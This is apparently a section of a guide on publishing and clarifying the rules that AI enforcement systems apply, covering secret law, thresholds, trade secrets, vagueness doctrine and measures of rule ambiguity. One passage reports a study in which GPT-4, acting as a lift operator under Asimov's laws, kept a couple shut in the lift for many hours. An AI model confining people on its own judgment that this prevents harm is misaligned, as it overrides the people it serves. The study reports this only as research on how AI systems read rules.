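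Gottfried Heinrich had more success in a dispute over his tennis racquets. Security staff ordered him off a plane in Vienna in September 2005 because they considered the racquets in his cabin baggage prohibited. The EU had published a general list of prohibited articles, which included baseball clubs "or similar instruments". The European Commission had then adopted more detailed measures in an annex that it did not publish, even though it had stressed in its own amending regulation that passengers needed clear information about which articles were prohibited.

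According to the European Court of Justice's *A List of Articles Prohibited on Board Aeroplanes Cannot Be Enforced* (2009), a press release on the judgment, the annex was not binding to the extent that it tried to impose obligations on individuals. Authorities cannot enforce a measure against people who had no chance to learn of it through proper publication. The ruling rests on the EU treaty's requirement that regulations be published, so it doesn't bind American courts, let alone a private platform. Yet it offers the most useful principle of the three cases. EU rules allowed officials to keep some security measures secret, but the list of prohibited articles was not one of them. Passengers need to know what they can't bring on board, but not how guards search for it.

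### Which layers are law

The same distinction helps classify the layers of an AI enforcer. Suppose everyone agrees that a florist's stand covered 35% of the pavement at noon. A layer works as law if changing it could still change whether she broke the rule or what she must pay. It works as method or evidence if changing it would affect only how the system finds the facts or how sure it must be of them. Manes relies on a similar contrast when he observes that nobody minds a judge sealing one search warrant, whereas secret rules about all searches would be intolerable.

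| Layer | How it works in the invented city | What the city should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Law | The ordinance |
| Internal guideline | Law, because it gives "unreasonable" its meaning | The 40% limit and how staff measure it |
| Labelled examples | The instructions are law; each label is a decision about one photograph | The instructions, with some borderline examples |
| Prompt | Law where it defines a breach, method elsewhere | Definitions and exceptions |
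| Model | Method, if the guideline defines the breach | What the model estimates, and which version is running |
| Threshold | Evidence if it sets certainty, law if it sets a degree | The certainty required, or where the line falls |
| Action | Law where it sets penalties or exemptions | Fines, exemptions and how repeat detections count |

When contractors label examples for an AI system, they can create a rule that nobody wrote. If they consistently favour café tables over fruit stalls, they create an exemption for cafés, and the city must then either publish that exemption or correct the labels.

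A prompt usually mixes law with method. "Do not count scaffolding" creates an exception that builders and shopkeepers have an interest in knowing. "Find the kerb before estimating the width" is advice on how to look at a photograph. The definition Manes uses classifies a text as law by its function. A prompt can therefore contain law even if it is technically software configuration and no official calls it binding, because officials have chosen to let its definitions govern every case, as a binding memo to staff would. The city doesn't have to print the whole prompt, provided that its published definitions and exceptions match the ones in the prompt.

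Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. Sometimes the threshold resembles a standard of proof. If the model estimates the probability that a stand covers more than 40% of the pavement, a threshold of 0.80 sets how sure officials must be before they fine someone. It doesn't change what shopkeepers may do. Standards of proof are still normally public, and the American government disclosed that it used reasonable suspicion even for its watch lists. The city should likewise say how much certainty it requires, but the figure 0.80 alone would mean little to a shopkeeper, and its meaning could change if an engineer retrained the model.

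In other systems, the score measures how bad something is. Suppose a platform's model rates the hostility of comments, and the platform removes those that score above 0.80. People can agree on what a comment says and still disagree about whether it is too hostile. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would forbid milder insults that were allowed before. The platform interprets the word "harassment" when it sets the threshold, so it should publish the threshold, preferably with examples of comments just above and just below it.

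The invented city's original model combines both problems in one score, because the score measures resemblance to earlier breaches. A low score might mean the photograph is blurred or the stand is narrow, and nobody can tell which. An operator that can't separate the two should treat the threshold as law, since moving it may change which stands are allowed.

If a city decides not to fine drivers who are less than 5 km/h over the limit, even when it is certain of their speed, it has made a rule for its own officials. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen calls such instructions decision rules and distinguishes them from conduct rules, which set out how the public must behave. MacIntosh uses this distinction to argue that announcing leniency can weaken the conduct rule. A driver who is 3 km/h over the limit can't complain about a lack of fair notice, because the limit was posted. But officials who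 keep the leniency secret can withdraw it from drivers they dislike, so the leniency still counts as law under the definition that Manes uses.

If a layer is called law, the operator has to justify keeping it secret, and nobody has to justify asking to see it. That doesn't prove that the operator must publish it in every circumstance, because evasion is sometimes a real danger. Manes offers five factors for judging particular secrets.

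### What AI providers publish

Companies that offer chatbots publish some of their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both have usage policies, which set out what users may not do. OpenAI also has a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution that it uses in training its model Claude. These two documents mainly describe how each company wants its models to behave, so they help users predict refusals, but they need not cover what would get a user's account closed.

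In 2023, Lazar called the publication of Claude's constitution a positive step, but he thought it left much to be desired because it was unclear how the model applied the text. Both judgements can be right because a law is distinct from the method of applying it. The constitution is a declared rule that outsiders can read and criticize. Training then turns it into behaviour, and the company may add classifiers with their own definitions, which publishing the constitution does not reveal.

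Suppose a crime novelist asks a chatbot how a poison works. The usage policy bans help with harming people, and the model specification directs the model to be useful to writers. A separate classifier flags her question, and after several flags the provider closes her account. She could have read both documents and still not known that a question for a novel might count against her, or that repeated flags could close her account. The definition of a prohibited request and the grounds for closing an account work as law, because they decide what users may do and what happens to them. The signals the classifier uses to spot prohibited requests are method, as long as they only help it apply the definition.

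A provider can publish a long and thoughtful constitution and still enforce secret rules. Because a ban can cut a person off from their work, a provider should be able to point to published grounds for imposing one.

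## Judge claims that a rule must stay secret

Operators who want to keep part of an operative rule secret usually give one of three reasons: people would evade the rule, publication would endanger security, or the rule contains a supplier's trade secret. Each reason is sometimes valid, but an operator with something to hide can also use it as an excuse. An assessor should therefore ask what would go wrong if a particular sentence of the rule became public.

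### Evasion

William Stuntz, an American legal scholar, put the case for secrecy bluntly in 2006. Dangerous terrorists use whatever information they have, he wrote, so there is "something deeply crazy" about debating in public which tactics the government should use to catch them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, quote him as an early voice for an argument that officials and companies now make about many kinds of algorithm. They reply that people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of cases. Their later article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), lists four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming:

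1. The system relies on an imperfect proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for what the operator really cares about.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change makes them look better to the system without making them any more deserving of a better result.

The fourth condition separates compliance from evasion. Suppose the invented city publishes its 40% limit, and a florist whose stand covers 45% of the pavement trims it to 38% to avoid a fine. Pedestrians now have the space that the city wanted for them. Suppose the city also publishes the times at which its camera van passes, 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. The florist can now pull a stand of any size indoors at 9:55 and push it out again at 10:05. Moving it takes her a few minutes, and the pavement stays blocked for the rest of the day, which a photograph taken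 at 10 doesn't show. The city should therefore publish the limit and keep the times secret. It can still announce that a van passes twice a day at varying hours.

Knowing the limit could help some people evade the ordinance, because the limit is a proxy for "unreasonable" obstruction. A shopkeeper might put out a stand that covers 39% of the width and blocks a wheelchair ramp. Secrecy does little to prevent this, since a shopkeeper who has never heard of the limit can block the ramp too. The city should instead add ramps to the guideline. As Cofone and Strandburg point out, a proxy that matches the real aim more closely improves decisions and is harder to game.

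Some attempts to outwit a system correct its mistakes. If people learned that the city's model fines dark objects that cover about 35% of the width or more, a florist whose dark stand covers 38% could paint it white and avoid a fine she didn't deserve. But a neighbour whose dark stand covers 43% could also paint his white and avoid a fine he deserved. The city can't publish the flaw only to the florist, but it can fix the model.

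A test that is easy to fool is usually inaccurate even when it is secret. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for a single stint of ten hours' volunteering, anyone can fake devotion in a weekend, but the test would select many unsuitable people even if nobody knew about it. If it looks for five years at ten hours a week, hardly anyone will fake it. The exception is a test that relies on something linked only by coincidence to what it is meant to detect. Police might identify a gang's members very reliably by watching who enters its hideout, until the gang finds out and moves. Many signals of spam and fraud are similarly easy to change once known. In 2014, the discussion site Reddit published its code except for the part that disguised vote counts to stop spammers' bots from manipulating the rankings.

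Publishing a rule can benefit an operator even when the signals it relies on are easy to fake. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that tries to tell strong candidates from weak ones by two features, one that causes good performance and one that is only correlated with it. When the firm publishes its algorithm, weak candidates fake the second feature, yet the firm can still be better off than if it had kept the algorithm secret, even if that feature is very easy to fake. This is a theoretical result about people who want to be chosen, so it does not show that a city gains by publishing camera times. But an operator who wants secrecy still has to explain how evasion would cause harm, not just that it would happen.

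Manes sets a similar burden for governments. His standard examples of rules that people could exploit are prosecutors' guidance on when to bring charges and the tax office's method of choosing whom to audit. But people can exploit almost any rule to some extent. Nearly every American police force publishes its policy on the use of force, although a criminal might conceivably take advantage of it. He would therefore accept secrecy only where people are especially likely to get round the rule, publishing it would really help them, and the damage would go beyond making officials' work a little harder. The camera times pass this test, because a florist who knows them can defeat the cameras altogether.

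### Rules addressed to officials

Operators have a subtler argument for keeping thresholds secret, based on the distinction between conduct rules for the public and decision rules for officials. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) imagines a world in which the public hears only the conduct rules and officials hear only the decision rules. He calls this "acoustic separation" and thinks real legal systems can approach it by transmitting some messages selectively. In an example from Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), judges might boldly announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, but excuse some ignorant defendants in technical language that only lawyers follow. This would let courts be merciful without weakening the public's reasons to learn the law.

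A speed camera's tolerance seems like a good candidate for secrecy, because drivers who knew that the city fined nobody below 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone might treat 55 as the limit.

The objection is that people are then governed by a rule they cannot know. *A Reply to Professor Meir Dan-Cohen* (1986) contrasts Dan-Cohen's idea with the aim in Jewish tradition that every citizen become learned enough to understand both kinds of rule. On that view, citizens share in the law rather than being told only the part that will make them behave.

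The objection is decisive when the hidden rule makes someone worse off than the declared rule would, and weaker when the hidden rule only spares people. An assessor can therefore ask whether a threshold could hurt someone who obeyed the declared rule. The speed tolerance could not, but a platform's threshold for hostile comments could, because it determines what counts as harassment. The city's threshold of 80% model confidence for issuing a fine could also hurt innocent people, since lowering it to 60% would produce more mistaken fines. Acoustic separation therefore gives no reason to hide the platform's threshold or the city's.

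Acoustic separation is also hard to maintain when a machine does the enforcing. Police officers vary in their leniency, but a camera applies the same tolerance every time. A delivery company with 200 vans will soon notice that its drivers never get tickets for speeds below 55, while a nurse with one car may never find out. Frequent offenders then have an advantage over everyone else. Once that happens, the operator would do better to publish the tolerance, or to lower it and enforce the posted limit.

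### Security

Governments often say that publishing the rules of a secret programme would expose the programme. Manes accepts this in principle but finds it applies less often than officials suggest. Before Snowden's leaks, the American government refused to publish its rules for handling Americans' messages that it picked up while spying on foreigners. Those rules revealed little about what the agencies could intercept, and keeping them secret mainly hid the protections that Americans were supposed to have.

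The case for secrecy also depends on how detailed the rule is. Instructions for installing a particular interception tool could help a target avoid it, whereas a statement of what officials may collect describes the limits of their power. Secrecy also achieves nothing if the activity is already common knowledge. For years the government refused to release its legal opinions on killing suspected terrorists with drones, although its officials discussed the killings with journalists.

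An airport that uses face recognition to find wanted people can likewise publish what puts someone on its watchlist and what happens after a match, without revealing where its less visible cameras are. If an operator claims that even the general criteria are too dangerous to publish, it should explain how an attacker would use them.

### Manes's five axes

These arguments rarely end in a yes or no, because an operator can publish part of a rule, publish it later, or show it only to some people. Manes therefore rates a secret law on five axes. The table applies them to two secrets of an imaginary online marketplace whose terms ban "counterfeit goods". The first is a ban criterion, under which staff treat any branded item as counterfeit if the seller has no invoice from an authorized dealer. The second is a detection signal. The system flags sellers whose photographs have the same backdrop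 as photographs from accounts the marketplace has closed, and a member of staff then inspects the goods.

| Axis | Question | Ban criterion | Detection signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| External effects | How badly does it affect outsiders? | People selling genuine second-hand bags lose their accounts | Some honest sellers have to wait for an inspection |
| Novelty | Could people foresee it from the public text? | No, since a genuine bag without an invoice isn't counterfeit | Mostly, since sellers expect checks on photographs |
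| Granularity | How much detail is public? | Only the word "counterfeit" | That the marketplace compares new listings with those of closed accounts |
| Duration | When will the secrecy end? | No date | At a yearly review, or when the signal stops working |
| Depth | Who knows about it? | The policy team | The engineers and an outside auditor |

The criterion does badly on every axis, and the marketplace could fix this by adding one sentence to its terms, without revealing how it finds counterfeiters. The signal does well enough to stay secret, because a counterfeiter who knew about it could avoid detection by hanging up a different sheet. But the signal can stay secret only if an inspection takes place before an account is closed. If a matching backdrop closed the account automatically, two honest flatmates who photographed their goods against the same wall could lose their businesses. The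 signal would then be a ban criterion too, and the marketplace would have to publish it or stop using it that way.

Manes offers the axes to locate disagreements but doesn't weight them. For AI enforcers, external effects and novelty should count most. A secret criterion for banning people still applies until its expiry date, and showing it to an auditor doesn't help a seller decide what stock to buy.

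Operators and critics have the most room to compromise on granularity. An American statute lets the FBI demand "electronic communication transactional records" from service providers without a court order, but does not define the phrase. The FBI resisted saying how it interpreted the phrase, arguing that this would reveal an investigative technique. After a court challenged this claim, the public learned that the FBI had interpreted it to include data that can locate a mobile phone. The disclosure showed the scope of the power without naming any suspects.

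### Registers and expiry dates

People can't dispute a secret rule in any of these respects unless they know it exists. Manes therefore argues that the existence of a secret law should never be secret, and that the public should know how far the practice extends. People can then ask for the text, go to court or press their representatives to look at it. Congress's secret laws come closer to meeting this standard than most. Rudesill, in *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, examined 36 years of defence and intelligence bills and found 124 public provisions that appear to give legal force to material in 94 classified annexes. None of the annexes has leaked, but the public text shows that they exist.

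Rudesill would allow secret law only under stricter conditions. The government would post a notice, which he calls a "bell ringer", whenever it made a new secret law, and Congress would see every secret law. Public laws, as the public understands them, would override secret legal opinions. No secret law could create a crime or widen an existing one. Each secret law would expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years.

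An automatic deadline is important because officials seldom end secrecy voluntarily. If disclosure carries any conceivable risk, the easiest decision is to keep the secret. Manes notes that President Obama had signalled for years that he wanted a broader debate about surveillance, yet the government began to release its legal opinions only after Snowden had leaked some.

The same conditions work for an AI enforcer with small changes. The marketplace could keep a public register with an entry such as "one unpublished signal for detecting counterfeit goods, adopted in March, due for review next March". The entry would not help a counterfeiter. Fraudsters may work out a signal in months, so a yearly deadline makes more sense than a four-year one. The marketplace should be able to renew the secrecy only by giving an outside reviewer new reasons. Rudesill's ban on secret crimes should apply in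 full to anything that defines a breach.

### Trade secrets

Private companies supply many AI enforcers, and they often object to disclosure even when the public body using the system does not. Tschider, in *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021), explains that trade secrecy suits them because other kinds of intellectual property are often unavailable for algorithms that AI creates. But a company that shares the details of a trade secret may lose that protection. Tschider also doubts that explaining a complex algorithm would tell people much about its safety or fairness.

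Cofone and Strandburg explain that trade secrecy gives companies time to recover the cost of an invention before rivals copy it. That reason doesn't apply if a public body built the system itself, and it is weak if the body paid a supplier to design one, because the price already covers the development. It is stronger for a product sold off the shelf. Even then, the secret could last far longer than the supplier needs to recover its costs. Rivals are normally free to take a product apart or invent it independently, which limits how long a trade secret lasts, but they can hardly do this with a system that runs inside an organization and whose results are scattered among thousands of people.

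The argument also applies to less of an operative rule than suppliers tend to claim. A supplier may own a method of measuring pavements from photographs, but not the city's decision that a stand may cover 40% of a pavement. A rival would gain nothing by reading that decision.

American courts have differed on suppliers' secrecy claims. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to give Eric Loomis, a convicted defendant, access to the proprietary algorithm that a court had used in sentencing him. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, reports that litigants had more success in disputes over health care, education and welfare. Courts in those disputes repeatedly held that due process requires public standards that people can find out and use to challenge a decision, and litigants obtained key information about how the systems worked.

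A 2017 ruling on teachers in Houston suggests that a supplier may be entitled to keep a formula secret even if a public body is not entitled to punish people with it. The school district judged teachers' work by scores from a private company's secret formula, and the teachers could not check the scores. The federal judge let their due process claim proceed, reasoning that if the secrecy made the procedure unfair, the remedy was to end the policy and leave the company's trade secrets alone.

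People who have no case of their own can try to obtain a rule through freedom-of-information law. Bloch-Wehba favours this route because journalists and campaigners can make requests, which takes some of the burden off litigants who are often poor. But the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that a company keeps the information private in practice and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption covers only information from outside the government, so it shouldn't protect a guideline that officials wrote themselves. States have their own laws for state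 and city records.

European law gives suppliers less room to refuse outright. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. Cofone and Strandburg cite the judgment in support of review by a trusted third party.

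In the United States, access still depends heavily on which court or records law applies. A public body can avoid much of this uncertainty by settling access before it buys a system. Its contract should let it publish every definition, exception and penalty in the system, and let an independent reviewer examine the rest. If a supplier refuses those terms, the public body should choose another.

### Who gets to see what

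An operator that needs to keep parts of a rule from fraudsters or competitors can still disclose some of it to the public, more to the person it has sanctioned, and all of it to an independent reviewer.

The public should see whatever functions as law: what the rule forbids, the exceptions, the penalties, and the level of certainty required for enforcement. In *The Transparency Tax*, Woods (2018) argues that openness about what a rule requires does little harm compared with openness about why officials chose it. Judges, for example, can sometimes agree on a result only if they don't have to agree on the reasons. So the city could publish its 40% limit without publishing every staff argument about it. It should also publish error rates, because knowing how often a camera is wrong doesn't help anyone dodge it. Cofone and Strandburg consider these rates safe to disclose in every case, and suggest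 that policymakers might ban a system whose operator has none to show.

Publishing the rules lets people plan ahead and campaign against bad rules, but it cannot prove that the software follows them. Releasing parts of the code would not help much either, since few people could read it.

The right to reasons gives a sanctioned person the further detail they need about their own case. If the marketplace tells a seller which three bags it judged to be fake and why, she can produce evidence that they are real. It need not add that her backdrop first attracted its attention. It can sensibly withhold this, because a fraud ring could open 20 accounts, wait for the bans and compare the explanations. But if the backdrop is the only evidence against her and the marketplace withholds it, she has nothing to answer, and it should not close her account. Even a full explanation covers only the person's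 own case, so a florist can learn why the city fined her, but not that it never fines the café next door.

An independent reviewer who sees the thresholds, the signals and the case log can find that out. The reviewer could be an auditor, a regulator or a judge who examines the material in private. Tschider proposes that companies deposit details of an AI system and its training for third parties to review. Every choice of reviewer has weaknesses. An auditor paid by the operator may want to be hired again, and a government agency is better placed to check a company than to check its own government. The reviewer must also understand both the software and the field in which it operates, and few people know enough about both.

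Cofone and Strandburg also suggest disclosing in phases. An operator would first disclose error rates and data sources. If the error rates were much higher for one group than another, the operator would have to justify the difference or reveal more. This would spare operators of well-run systems a full investigation, but it works only if someone checks the first figures.

Private review cannot replace publication. The judges who read the airline identification policy in private could vouch for its clarity, but passengers still couldn't read it. Reviewers also need the power to announce that secrecy is no longer justified. Without it, they would be like the senators who knew how officials were interpreting section 215 but could only hint at it.

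## Test whether the rule is clear enough

A published rule can still be unclear. If a city ordinance says that "no business shall unreasonably obstruct the pavement", a greengrocer knows that she may not block it completely, but not whether she may put out a second row of crates. American courts have been deciding for more than a century when a law is too vague to enforce, and researchers have more recently tried to measure how much readers disagree about a rule.

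### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, American courts can strike down a law whose wording is too unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), a briefing for legislators, a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it prohibits and must not encourage arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement.

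The first ground is fair notice, which means that people have a real chance to learn what the law forbids before they act. An Oklahoma law punished state contractors who paid workers less than the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A contractor could not tell which of several wages was the current rate, or where the locality ended. In *Connally v. General Construction Co* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application".

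Ordinary words can give fair notice when the setting makes their meaning clear. In Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972), the Supreme Court considered a ban on noise that disturbed schools. McCarl (2014) explains in *Incoherent and Indefensible* that the Court found the ban clear enough because people could judge a disturbance by its effect on a school's normal activities. Similarly, a ban on "obstructing" a fire exit is clearer than a ban on "obstructing" a pavement, because any object in front of a fire exit is in the way.

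The second ground concerns the discretion a vague rule gives officials. An ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, punished "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and many other kinds of people as vagrants. Police there arrested two white women and two Black men who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the ordinance. The officers denied that race played any part and said the car had stopped near a used-car lot that burglars had broken into before, although there was no evidence of a break-in that night. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance on both grounds.

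In Kolender v. Lawson (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who wandered the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification. The Court objected because each officer could decide what was credible. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might have upheld a law that listed acceptable documents.

In Johnson v. United States (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for "conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains that the clause combined two uncertainties, because judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit a given crime and then decide how much risk was serious. The court struck the clause down even though some crimes plainly fell within it.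 A platform creates the same two uncertainties if it bans posts that "could contribute to serious harm", because its system has to predict what readers typically do with such a post and then decide how much harm is serious.

The Supreme Court now treats the prevention of arbitrary enforcement as the more important of the two grounds.

### Limits of the doctrine

Rice points out in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that American courts must first decide how strictly to examine a law for vagueness. They are strictest with criminal laws and laws that affect speech. They are more lenient with civil penalties, which do less damage, and with business regulation. Outside free-speech cases, McCarl counted only four criminal laws that the Supreme Court had struck down entirely for vagueness since the New Deal of the 1930s. Three of them dealt with vagrancy or loitering.

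A florist who challenged a civil fine for her stand would therefore be unlikely to win. She might have a better chance arguing that the ordinance is too vague as applied to her stand than challenging it as a whole. One court accepted such an argument from a camper who had sat naked outside his tent. The campground's rules prohibited conduct that "interferes with, impedes or disrupts" its use, and the court thought ordinary people would disagree about whether he had broken them.

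The doctrine also applies only to governments. The Fourteenth Amendment limits what a "state" may do, so a user cannot invoke it when a platform closes her account for "objectionable" content. Private operators can still use the courts' two questions to test their own rules, and they have a reason to because, as argued earlier, companies govern.

Critics have long complained that the vagueness doctrine is itself vague. Justice Felix Frankfurter called indefiniteness "itself an indefinite concept", and *Vagueness as Impossibility* faults the Supreme Court for never providing an intelligible standard. McCarl goes further, arguing that the doctrine has nothing to do with vagueness. Uncertain words are everywhere in the law, and he thinks the Court struck down the vagrancy laws because they threatened people's liberty.

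*Vagueness as Impossibility* proposes asking instead whether people can comply. It argues that most of the laws the court has struck down for vagueness made people conform either to facts they could not know or to the purely subjective impressions of others. A Cincinnati ordinance, for example, punished groups for behaving on the pavement in ways "annoying" to passers-by. The proposal fits AI enforcers well. If a platform bans whatever its undisclosed model scores above 0.80, users have to conform to a fact they cannot know.

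The criticism matters less to an assessor than to a judge, who has to decide whether a law is void and so needs a line between clear and vague. An assessor can compare two wordings and recommend the clearer one.

### When the enforcer is consistent

Supporters of AI enforcement can use the second ground to argue for it. If vague laws are dangerous mainly because officers can use them against people they dislike, then a system that treats like cases alike removes much of the danger. Unlike the Jacksonville police, who chose which car to stop, the invented city's model gives the same photograph the same score whoever owns the shop.

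That is a real gain, but it doesn't improve fair notice. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law says that a robot may not injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. The model shut them in the lift and kept them there when the researchers said that 8 hours had passed, and then another 8. Even if the model always decided this way, few passengers who had read Asimov's laws beforehand would have expected it.

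Applying a vague rule consistently also doesn't settle who decides what its words mean. A Chicago ordinance against loitering applied to people who stayed in one place "with no apparent purpose". In City of Chicago v. Morales (1999), the Supreme Court objected that this left lawmaking to "the moment-to-moment judgment of the policeman on his beat". If Chicago gave the same words to a camera system, the labellers, the prompt writer and the manager who sets the threshold would decide what counts as an apparent purpose. They would decide once instead of thousands of times, but the city council still would not have made the decision. If the labellers mark teenagers outside a shop as loitering and tourists on the same spot as sightseeing, the system will repeat that prejudice wherever it is used.

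A consistent model also doesn't determine where the city points its cameras. Hessick (2017) argues that arbitrary enforcement occurs even under clear laws, because prosecutors have so much freedom to choose whom to charge. A city that sends its camera van only to poorer streets is making a similar choice, even if the model scores every photograph fairly.

Operators sometimes propose to warn people before fining them. A warning helps with notice, but it does not restrain whoever defines the offence. Chicago's ordinance included a similar step, since police could arrest only people who had disobeyed an order to move on. The dissenting judges thought the order gave enough notice, and only three of the nine judges would have struck down the ordinance for lack of notice alone. Six struck it down because of the discretion it gave the police.

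The city could deal with most of the problem by publishing its 40% guideline. American courts allow officials to fix a vague law by issuing clarifications like this. *Vagueness as Impossibility* calls this a contradiction, because the vagueness doctrine exists largely to stop legislatures from handing their work to officials. The objection has force if the streets department chose 40% on its own authority, but much less if the council voted for it. In both cases, the published number gives shopkeepers notice, and it would give them just as much if inspectors with tape measures enforced it.

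### Disagreement among models

He and colleagues measured how unclear a rule is by giving several readers the same rule and case and recording how much their verdicts differed. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and rewrote them as commands, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The cases came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The readers were five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which judged whether each response complied.

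The researchers measured disagreement as entropy. If a share p of the models classify a response as compliant, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The rule's score is the average entropy over all the cases.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. The models disagreed most often on a command to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", in more than 85% of cases. One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so it is hard to say whether, for example, a recipe for lentil soup breaks the rule by not mentioning it.

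He and his colleagues tested two remedies, each on 5,000 conversations. One was to leave the rule unchanged and tell every model to read it in the same way. They wrote 12 such instructions, based on principles that judges use to interpret statutes. One was to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another was to serve the rule's purpose. The other remedy was to have a model rewrite the rule until different readings led to the same verdict.

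| Rule, shortened | Remedy | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | Best shared reading | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | Best shared reading | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | Best shared reading | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | Best shared reading | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrate caution | Best shared reading | 0.56 | 0.42 |
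| Minimize threats to humanity | New wording | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | New wording | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | New wording | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | New wording | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | New wording | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The figures for shared readings somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they show whichever of the 12 instructions worked best for each rule. No single instruction worked best for all five rules. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 instructions did more harm than good once the researchers counted the disagreements these instructions created in cases where the models had previously agreed.

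The two halves of the table measure different things, so new wording may not have as large an advantage as it appears to. For the rewriting experiment, the researchers had a single model judge each case 12 times, once under each instruction. This tests whether one model's verdicts change with the instruction, not whether different models agree, and the two tests can give very different results. The five models disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other, yet the single model hardly ever changed its verdict on it. An operator who had tested only that model would have mistaken one of the least clear rules in the set for one of the clearest.

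Rewriting can also produce agreement by changing what the rule demands. One of the methods turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Seven people checked the new wordings for changes of meaning, and a majority accepted each revision in the table. Even so, the rule on torture originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revision requires only that the response not "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe arguably breaks the old version, because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly complies with the new one. The change may be an improvement, but whoever has authority over the rule should decide whether to make it, not the model that edits the text.

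### The DELTA score

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a measure that works with human readers as well as models. They call it DELTA, short for Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity. An assessor collects realistic cases and asks a varied group of raters whether the rule permits each one. If x is the share of raters who say that it does, the disagreement about that case is

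d = 4x(1 − x).

The formula is based on the chance that two raters picked at random disagree, with one saying yes and the other no. That chance is 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half. Doubling it gives d, which ranges from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the raters split evenly. The DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases.

Suppose the invented city wants to compare its ordinance with a rule that businesses must "leave 1.5 metres clear". It describes three objects to a group of shopkeepers, with these imaginary results:

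| Case | x for "unreasonably obstruct" | d | x for "leave 1.5 metres clear" | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café tables that leave 2 metres | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| A flower stand that leaves 1.8 metres | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| A potted fern that leaves 1.6 metres, with fronds hanging into the gap | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| DELTA score | | 0.73 | | 0.12 |

The second wording is much clearer for these cases, though a clearer rule is not always a better one. It still leaves out how to measure, so for the fern, some shopkeepers measured from the pot and others from the fronds. The city could fix that by adding half a sentence.

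Dong and colleagues ask each rater whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers no to both questions counts as half a vote for "permitted". If every rater does this, x is 0.5 and d is 1, which makes sense because a rule that leaves everyone undecided is not clear.

They also built a cheaper version in which language models generate the cases and replace the human raters. To test it, they wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to precise legal tests, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The researchers then ranked the policies by human disagreement and by simulated disagreement. The two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship,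 and the test covered only one subject area.

It was still much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was, which gave ratings only weakly related to what people thought. In another test, the researchers wrote some policies that sounded vague but led to agreement, and others that sounded decisive but led to conflict. The models' direct ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness, so it does not show how often such policies occur, but it is a reason for assessors not to rely on asking a chatbot whether a rule is clear.

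A DELTA score depends on the cases and raters used. If the city had asked about objects that leave 4 metres clear, both wordings would have scored close to 0. A city therefore cannot interpret a score of 0.73 without knowing the cases and raters behind it, or compare it with a score from a study that used different ones. An operator could also make an unclear rule look clear by choosing easy cases, so someone else should choose them. Complaints and cancelled fines are good sources of cases.

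### Lists of principles and real disputes

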